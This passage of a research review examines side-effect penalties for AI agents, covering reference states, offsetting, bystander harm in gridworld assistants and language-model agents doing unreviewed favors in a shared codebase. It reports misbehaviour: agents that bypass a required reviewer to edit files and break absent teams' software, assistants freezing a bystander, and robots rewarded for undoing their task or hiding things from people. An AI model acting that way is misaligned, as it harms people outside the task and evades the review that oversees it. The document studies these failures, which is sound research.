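The never-acting state is hard to know because it depends on what A would have done, so the robot needs a model of A as well as of the fridge. In the sushi restaurant, the agent estimated the reference state from its own experience of waiting, and assumed that nothing would change in states where it had never tried waiting. This worked about as well there as an exact model. It would work less well in a kitchen where people come in on some days and not others.

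Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the example of a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. On those occasions the agent shouldn't interfere, and otherwise it shouldn't break the vase. An average over both cases can't express both requirements. For example, suppose A comes for the curry on one day in ten. B's average reference value is then 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−20) = −3.8.

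On a day when A comes, B's value falls to −20, well below the average of −3.8, so the robot again has a reason to stop A. On the other nine days, B's value starts at −2, and the robot can make her lose 1.8 steps without any penalty. The robot should instead compare each day with the same day without its own actions. A simulator can replay a day with the same random events while the robot stands still, but Krakovna and colleagues don't see how to do this outside simulations.

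The never-acting state also gives the agent a reason to undo its own work, a behavior researchers call offsetting. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of methods for limiting an agent's effects, points out that the penalty favors reversing earlier actions as far as possible, even if the reversal does harm. Suppose the robot's task is to bring the curry to A, who is ill in bed and wouldn't have got it otherwise. The delivery lowers B's value from −2 to −20. After collecting its reward for the delivery, the robot can cancel the penalty by taking the plate back before A starts eating. A is then as well off as she would have been without the robot, so the formula registers no loss for her either.

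Some offsetting is desirable, such as closing a fridge that the robot opened. Krakovna and colleagues argue that this differs from taking away A's meal because the meal is the goal of the task, while opening the fridge is only a means to it. They suggest rewarding the agent for every state in which the task is complete, instead of for the moment of completion. If the robot keeps receiving its reward only while A has her curry, it has a reason to leave the plate where it is.

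The other alternative is to compare against the state that would exist if the agent had skipped only its current action. This avoids both interference and offsetting but fails in the story of the front door and the vase. It also doesn't fit a reward that arrives only at the end. The robot's last action is to walk out of the kitchen, and if it had skipped that action, the same broken pan would still be on the floor. The comparison would show no loss, so the designer would have to apply the penalty at every step.

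### Why the two-stage model hides the problem

In the two-stage model, A can't eat the curry while the robot is making its salad, so the initial state is almost as good a reference state as the never-acting state. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues leave reference states other than the initial state to future work. Their doll experiment with the reduction-only form couldn't have revealed an interference incentive of this kind, because no other agent touched the doll while agent 1 was learning where to put it.

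A robot in the two-stage model can still interfere in advance. Suppose both students arrive after the robot has left, A arrives before B, and B is the one on crutches. If the robot changes nothing, A needs 2 steps and B needs 60, an average value of −31. If the robot hides the curry where only B will look, A needs 20 steps and B needs 2, which raises the average to −11. A robot with the average form hides the curry if this takes fewer than 20 extra steps. The garden fence similarly protected one agent by blocking another's path.

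The reduction-only form prevents this. B's value in the initial state is already −60, because A's meal is part of the future B can expect. Hiding the curry brings no reward for B's gain and incurs a penalty for A's loss. The simplest reference state therefore works well in the setting for which Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues designed it. Problems arise when a designer uses the same formula for a robot that works while people are at home.

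### Helping one person at another's expense

The considerate reward protects only the people it includes. If a student has no value function in the distribution, or a coefficient of zero, the robot isn't penalized for harming her. If she has a very small probability or coefficient, the robot will harm her for a small benefit to itself or someone else. A better reference state doesn't help a student who is left out, because the formula never evaluates her position in that state.

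The study of users and bystanders by Yang and colleagues tests this case with Disempower-Grid, a test suite that places a user, a bystander and an assistant in a 5 × 5 grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each receive a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, then get a new goal in a random square. Only the assistant learns; the other two follow fixed path-planning rules, and boxes in the way stop them.

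The researchers trained assistants with two objectives. One was to raise the user's empowerment, measured three steps ahead, and the other was to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. The table gives the percentage of 100 generated layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

| What the assistant can do | Raises the user's empowerment | Helps with the user's inferred goal |
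|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

More capable assistants did not always do more harm. Among assistants that raised the user's empowerment, the rate of harm fell from 56% to 31% when they could move any box. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants had more ways to help the user and so got in the bystander's way less often. The choice of objective made a large difference for the two stronger kinds of assistant but no significant difference for the two weaker kinds.

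The ability to freeze the bystander had the most striking effect. Assistants that helped with an inferred goal used it repeatedly when the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The other objective already modeled the bystander as moving at random, so assistants had less to gain from freezing it. Neither objective gave any weight to the bystander's interests. The difference came from a modeling choice unrelated to protecting the bystander, so designers can't rely on it to prevent this kind of interference.

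Some of the harm was less deliberate. An assistant that could only push boxes pushed them towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. In another layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner. The user's goal never appeared there, so the assistant had no reason to move the box.

That last case shows how much the results depend on the reference. An assistant that did nothing would also have left the bystander in the corner, so compared with inaction, the trained assistant did no harm. An assistant that moves boxes at random sometimes frees the bystander. The percentages therefore combine harm with failure to help, and could be quite different if measured against inaction. Empowerment can also miss some losses. Krakovna and colleagues point out that it stays the same if an agent loses access to one state and gains access to another,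 even if the agent cared only about the first.

Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximized the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, with a coefficient of 1 for each. They tested it in 106 layouts where an assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. The combined objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of these layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander collected more reward, but the user collected less, which an owner who bought the assistant for its help might not accept. The method would also need to know what each additional bystander can do.

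### Favors that break other people's software

The agents discussed so far were small learners in gridworlds. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) reports a related failure in language-model agents, programs that use a large language model to choose actions such as reading and editing files. These agents were not trained with a considerate reward, so the results don't test that method, but they show how helping a visible colleague can harm people who are not there.

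Two agents, Alice and Bob, work on separate tasks in a shared codebase. Each can edit only their own files and scores points only for their own task. Alice's task requires a change to one of Bob's files, and the rules require her to request it from a reviewer. The reviewer answers during two warm-up tasks and then stops responding for the next ten. Bob can still edit his file, and if he makes the change for Alice without a review, the researchers count it as a favor.

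Three absent teams also have software that may depend on the file. Five of the ten tasks are traps, in which the obvious change breaks an absent team's software but a more careful change doesn't. For example, Alice may need to fetch 1,000 records at once, but the shared limit is 100. Bob can raise the limit for everyone, which causes a failure elsewhere, or add a separate limit for Alice. To decide whether a favor did harm, the researchers undo only that favor and check whether the absent team's failing tests pass again.

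Across four models, Bob did a favor in 46.9% of tasks, although he gained nothing by it. He explicitly refused in only 1.4%. In about half of the favors, he acted on a request that Alice had sent to the reviewer, not to him. Of the favors on trap tasks, 43.7% harmed an absent team. The models differed widely, from at most 1.4% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to as much as 75.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

This complicates the explanation of over-helping, since Bob's score included no reward for Alice's gains. Choudhury and colleagues do not claim to know why the agents helped. Removing the reward for other agents' gains may therefore not stop an agent built on a language model from offering help.

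Choudhury and colleagues then tried to make the favors safer, using one model, GPT-6-Luna, and 200 trap tasks for each condition. With the harm penalty, both agents lost 10 points for every failed test belonging to an absent team. The two kinds of feedback deducted no points. After each task, raw feedback listed the failures and the files responsible, and causal feedback also identified the exact change. The last two columns follow from the first two.

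| Condition | Tasks with a favor | Share of favors that did harm | Harmful favors per 100 tasks | Safe favors per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 77.5% | 43.9% | 34 | 43.5 |
| Harm penalty | 70.5% | 24.1% | 17 | 53.5 |
| Raw feedback | 82.5% | 25.5% | 21 | 61.5 |
| Causal feedback | 87.0% | 20.7% | 18 | 69 |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favors, which Choudhury and colleagues attribute partly to reduced cooperation. The total number of favors also fell, and Alice's success rate dropped from 77.5% to 70.5%. But safe favors became more common, so most of the improvement probably came from more careful work. Individual cases show both effects. In one, Bob withheld a favor that would have been harmless. In another, he added an optional setting to a shared function for Alice instead of changing how it worked for everyone.

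The harm penalty resembles the reduction-only form, because the agents lose points for making absent teams worse off and gain none for making them better off. But these agents read about the penalty in their instructions, whereas a considerate agent learns from its reward over many thousands of steps. The agents also learned from the instructions and regular reports of lost points that absent teams existed and had been harmed. Since feedback without a penalty worked about as well, this information may have mattered more than the lost points.

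All the interventions also relied on tests that someone had written for the absent teams. A team without tests would be like a student without a value function. Every trap had a safe solution, so the experiment doesn't show what the agents would do if every favor harmed someone, as in the frying pan example, where the pan always ends up further away from one of the students.

### The case for help

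A ban on help would prevent most of these problems. When Choudhury and colleagues told the agents to make only changes that their own tasks needed, the favors stopped and Bob still finished his own work, but Alice, who depended on him, finished none of hers. A milder rule, to send requests only to the reviewer, reduced favors from 86% to 61% of tasks but left the share that did harm almost unchanged at about 44%. Bob could still read Alice's requests in the shared channel.

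The reduction-only form can be just as unhelpful. In the gridworlds of Tong and colleagues, a person is stuck in a vat from the beginning. A reduction-only agent incurs no penalty for walking past, whether the baseline is the initial state or the state that would result if it never acted, because the person is stuck in both and their value is already low. The idea that the present arrangement may already reflect what people want hardly applies here.

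A designer who wants the robot to free a trapped student but leave the cupboards alone could pay for gains at a lower rate than for losses:

F(s′) = Σ P(V)·[min(V(s′), V(s₀)) + g·max(V(s′) − V(s₀), 0)]

With g = 0 this is the reduction-only form, and with g = 1 it is the average form. Suppose g is 0.1, the coefficients are 1, and only one student will use the kitchen. The robot will spend up to 4 steps to save her 40, but it won't spend a step on an oven that saves her 2. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues didn't test such a mixture. It would make the robot meddle less, but the robot would still act on a large gain that the designer had wrongly imagined. The mixture would also need a better reference state than s₀ in a kitchen where people come and go.

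Asking first is a more direct remedy. In a small test with 100 tasks, Choudhury and colleagues kept the reviewer available throughout. Bob did no favors, and Alice completed 93% of her tasks, compared with 54% when the reviewer answered only during the warm-up. She got more help than before, and it came from a reviewer who could check how a change would affect the absent teams. A household robot could likewise ask a student whether she wants the oven on. The two-stage model doesn't allow this, because the robot finishes and leaves before she arrives.

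## What the gridworld experiments show and leave untested

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested the considerate reward in small gridworlds they designed, with other agents whose behavior they fixed in advance. The results are clean, partly because these settings removed most of what makes learning difficult.

### The settings

The appendix to the 2021 preprint covers the garden, the doll, the mail room and both versions of Craft-World, but not the kitchen. Alamdari and colleagues added the kitchen in their workshop paper later that year, with the same basic settings.

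All these worlds are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. The agents use Q-learning with a table of estimates. They usually take the action with the highest estimate but sometimes try one at random. The researchers used no discounting, set α₁ to 1, and repeated each experiment ten times.

The learning rate is also 1. This number sets how far Q-learning moves an old estimate towards the new one after each step. With a rate of 1 and no discounting, the new estimate simply replaces the old one:

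Q(s, a) ← r + max Q(s′, a′)

A learning rate of 1 works well in a deterministic world, where the same action always has the same result, but badly if chance is involved. Suppose a student needs 8 steps to make a meal on nine days out of ten and 50 steps on the tenth. Her value is −12.2, but the estimate would jump to −8 after an ordinary day and to −50 after a bad one.

| Experiment | Source of information about the other agents | Training of the acting agent |
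|---|---|---|
| Craft-World, one agent after the other | 400,000 training steps | 700 runs of 700,000 steps |
| Craft-World, both at once | Handwritten rule | 3 runs of 10 million steps |
| Garden | 300,000 training steps | 3 runs of 200,000 steps |
| Doll | 900,000 training steps | 3 runs of 200,000 steps |
| Mail room | List of places where each agent can start its task | 3 runs of 200,000 steps |
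| Kitchen | 800,000 training steps, including those for the unmodified reward | 8 runs of 200,000 steps |

The researchers trained the other agents first in four of the six experiments. The 700 Craft-World runs took about two and a half hours on one computer, and the whole kitchen experiment took 38 seconds.

### What the results establish

With enough training in worlds like these, Q-learning finds the best policy for any reward the designer specifies. The experiments are therefore close to worked examples, and anyone with a map of the grid could check the answers by hand. For the simultaneous version of Craft-World, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues calculated by hand the values of α₂ at which the agent's behavior changes.

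The ten repetitions use the same layout and vary only the agent's random exploration. If all ten runs agree, the agent learns reliably in that layout, but other layouts remain untested. The tables give steps and returns as single numbers, with no measure of spread.

The acting agent also had very good information. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues say they used simple distributions to make the results easier to follow. The agent was given the exact value function that would apply, except in the doll experiment, where there were six possibilities. In the mail room, which uses skills instead of value functions, it was given the true distribution, in which each of five agents was equally likely to come next.

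The experiments support the claim that if the agent knows, or nearly knows, how well others could do from each final state, the considerate reward makes it shut the fridge, disinfect the kitchen and return the key. This was worth checking because the best policy for a reward isn't always the one its designer intended. In the Craft-World runs, for example, the agent hauled wood that the other agent could have fetched just as easily.

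The results don't show how often the considerate reward would beat the alternatives. The researchers designed each kitchen scenario to illustrate a property of the method, so the four scenarios aren't a sample of the situations a household robot would meet.

### What the experiments left out

None of the experiments used a broad distribution over goals. In the kitchen, the next agent's task had a probability of 1, so the robot counted any harm to that task in full. If the next agent instead had one of 100 equally likely goals, and the robot's mess added 40 steps to only one of them, the expected loss would be 0.4 steps. A robot with coefficients of 1 wouldn't take even one step to clean up. Damage that affects many goals, such as a fridge full of spoiled food, would still matter. A test with many goals would show which harms are too small to influence the robot after averaging.

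The experiments do little to test the effect of wrong estimates, although the 2022 paper warns that an inaccurate distribution could lead to harmful behavior. The own-ability baseline tests one mistake, assuming that the next agent is like the robot. In the Peanut scenario, that mistake left the allergic agent without a meal. The researchers didn't add errors of different sizes to the value functions to see how much inaccuracy the method tolerates.

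The other agents never adapt or bargain. Even in the simultaneous version of Craft-World, the second agent can't agree to take turns or learn to fetch the key earlier. A real student might notice that the robot always cleans up and stop cleaning up herself, and her old value function would then no longer match her behavior.

All the agents stored their estimates in tables. A larger environment would need a neural network, which can misjudge states unlike those in its training. The acting agent would make such errors worse, because it looks for final states with a high F and would tend to find those the network overrates. Krakovna and colleagues' future-task agent caused more side effects when a neural network replaced the exact calculation, and a considerate agent could have the same problem.

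The reduction-only form appears only in the doll experiment, and the result is a diagram of where the agent leaves the doll. There are no numbers for how many steps anyone gained or lost, or for the effect of raising the coefficient with this form.

If tested in the kitchen, the reduction-only form should lead to the same behavior as the average form in Salad, Peanut and Salt, because the average form left the next agent exactly as well off as at the start. In Cookies, it should also lead the robot to leave the oven off. A comparison involving several people with conflicting needs would be more informative, because the two forms differ most when one person's gain is another's loss.

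### Side effects on knowledge and belief

In all these experiments, the acting agent and the others can see the whole environment. The 2023 paper *Epistemic Side Effects* drops this assumption for the person who acts next. Klassen and colleagues define an epistemic side effect as a change in an agent's knowledge or beliefs that isn't part of the stated objective. Standard reward functions depend on the state of the world and not on anyone's beliefs about it, so they leave such changes out.

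The paper counts a belief as knowledge only if it is true. A person can therefore lose knowledge without changing her mind. If somebody secretly eats the chocolate cake in the fridge, she still expects to have it after dinner, but she is now wrong. The paper discusses three types of epistemic side effect:

- An AI system can cause false beliefs by passing on misinformation, by acting in a way that people misinterpret, or by changing something without their knowledge.
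- It can cause ignorance, for example by moving objects to places that people don't know about.
- It can cause true beliefs that do harm. For example, a virtual assistant tells Bob that the mall is open, and he goes there and catches a disease because he doesn't know there is a pandemic.

To adapt the considerate reward, Klassen and colleagues had to replace the value function V(s). If a person can't see the whole state, her choices depend on what she has observed, so the state alone doesn't determine her expected return. They therefore use a value function V(h, s), where h is the history of her observations. When the robot reaches a terminal state s′, it receives

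α₁·r(s, a, s′) + γ·α₂·Σ P(V)·V(h, s′)

In the earlier example of the rearranged cupboards, s′ records where the plates are now, but h contains no information that they have moved, so V(h, s′) includes the student's wasted trip to the old cupboard.

The paper also suggests a version that gives no reward for improvements:

min(Σ P(V)·V(h, s′), Σ P(V)·V(⟨⟩, s₀))

Here ⟨⟩ is an empty history. Unlike the 2022 formula, this one averages over the value functions before it takes the minimum, so it wouldn't penalize the robot for moving the pots in the earlier example of the student who probably wants soup. If the value functions belonged to different people, one person's gain could offset another's loss. The researchers didn't test this version.

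### Two cupboards, a wet floor and expired food

The experiments take place in another small kitchen. A robot cooks a meal, and then a simulated human comes in. The human hasn't watched the robot work and can't see inside closed cupboards. Klassen and colleagues compare their method with the unmodified reward and with a considerate reward that wrongly assumes the human can see everything. The table shows how much the robot's behavior changes the human's return.

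| Test | Unmodified reward | Human assumed to see everything | Human's actual view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: human needs the dishes | −7 | 0 | 0 |
| B: human needs the utensils | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| C: human needs the dishes but opens only one cupboard | −∞ | 0 | 0 |
| D: warning sign on a wet floor | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| E: expired food in a cupboard | −8 | −8 | 0 |

In tests A to C, the robot needs utensils from the corner cupboard and dishes from the right one, and can leave them in either. It doesn't know whether the human will want utensils or dishes. With the unmodified reward, it puts everything in the corner, which is quickest. If it assumes the human can see everything, it puts everything in the right cupboard, which is easier for the human to reach. With the new method, it takes four extra steps to put each item back where the human expects it.

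Test B provides the clearest evidence about wrong estimates. The robot that wrongly assumed the human could see everything left the human one step worse off than the robot with no concern for the human. The difference is small, but it shows that a robot using a wrong model of a person can leave them worse off than one that ignores their interests.

In test C, the robot's model of the human has a different error: the robot expects the human to check the second cupboard if the first is empty. The new method still gets everything back in its place, but this depends on the coefficient α₂, which was 4.01. The robot expects that leaving everything in the corner would delay the human by 7 steps half of the time, or 3.5 on average. At α₂ = 1, it wouldn't take four steps to prevent that delay, so at least one item would end up in the wrong cupboard. A human who opens only one cupboard might then never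 find what they need.

The papers don't explain why α₂ is 4.01, but the behavior probably changes at 4. Putting everything in the right cupboard makes the human take one extra step half of the time, or 0.5 on average. With a weight of 4.01, the robot will take up to 2.005 extra steps to prevent this, just enough for a two-step detour.

In test D, the floor is wet, but the human can't see this without the warning sign. The robot takes two extra steps to avoid knocking the sign over. A robot that assumes the human can see the wet floor has no reason to protect the sign. In test E, if the cupboard stays open, the human will see food inside without knowing it has expired. The human would take three steps to get it and lose another 5 in reward from being sick, so the robot takes one step to close the door.

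### Where the extended method falls short

The human never watches the robot in these tests, so h is always empty when the robot finishes. The experiments therefore don't test cases where people see what the robot does and draw the wrong conclusion. They don't test misinformation either, since the robot has no way to communicate.

Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't penalize false beliefs as such. The robot loses reward only if a belief lowers the human's expected return. If it breaks a cup that nobody will use again and hides the pieces, it receives no penalty for the deception. It would even be rewarded for creating a false belief that improved the human's return. The method also has difficulty with people whose goal is to find something out, because it doesn't represent their beliefs explicitly.

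Test E shows how a robot can benefit from concealment. The robot keeps the human healthy by hiding the food, although a person would probably prefer a warning. *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, the 2022 workshop version of the paper, by Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, raises a similar concern about a news app that censors bad news to avoid upsetting its readers.

Rewarding the robot for keeping people's beliefs stable would be simpler, but Klassen and colleagues point out that stable beliefs may be undesirable when the world is changing. For example, if the robot has to move the plates, the student should learn where they are now.

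The robot also needs a good model of how the human will behave. The experiments used a hand-written set of possible human policies. The workshop version proposes that the robot could instead simulate the human by sampling reward functions the human might have, training a policy for each, and estimating the values. This assumes that the robot knows what the human can observe and that both have equivalent actions. The second assumption would bring back the problem from the Salt scenario, where the robot was taller than the next agent.

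Real people also forget things, hold conflicting beliefs and miss obvious conclusions, whereas in many formal models people believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Klassen and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a sufficiently advanced language model might be able to predict what people would believe in a given situation. They listed this as future work, along with the question of what to do when many people have conflicting objectives.

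The workshop version includes a standard checklist with a box for fragile results, meaning those that rest on strong assumptions, come from tasks or models that aren't leading-edge, or are very sensitive to the settings. Klassen and colleagues ticked the box without saying which of these applied. At least the second clearly does, since they describe the computing requirements as trivial.

### Replications and larger tests

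The researchers published the code for both the considerate and the epistemic experiments. A few web searches for the papers' titles and the code found no independent use of it. This is weak evidence that nobody has repeated the experiments, because such searches easily miss a paper that only cites the method or reimplements it under another name.

In their 2024 paper on pluralistic alignment, Alamdari and colleagues restate selected results from 2022 without adding new evidence, and they describe the work as "possible first steps".

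Other groups have run larger tests of related ideas. Yang and colleagues used randomly generated layouts in Disempower-Grid, which gives a better idea of how often harm occurs, but they measured people's empowerment instead of their expected return. In 2026, Choudhury and colleagues tested language-model agents on more realistic tasks, but they described the harm penalty in the agents' instructions instead of training the agents on it. Neither study tests whether an agent can learn to protect other people's expected returns in a large environment.

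The 2022 paper suggests SafeLife as an interesting environment for considering other agents. Researchers could, for example, add agents that use the green patterns, including some that benefit when a pattern is kept and others that benefit when it is removed. They would train a neural network to estimate each agent's value, including in damaged grids, and then let the acting agent do its task. They could run the other agents afterwards to measure how much each had gained or lost under the average form, the reduction-only form and a self-regarding penalty. They could also add errors to the value estimates to find out when a considerate agent starts to do more harm than one that considers only itself.
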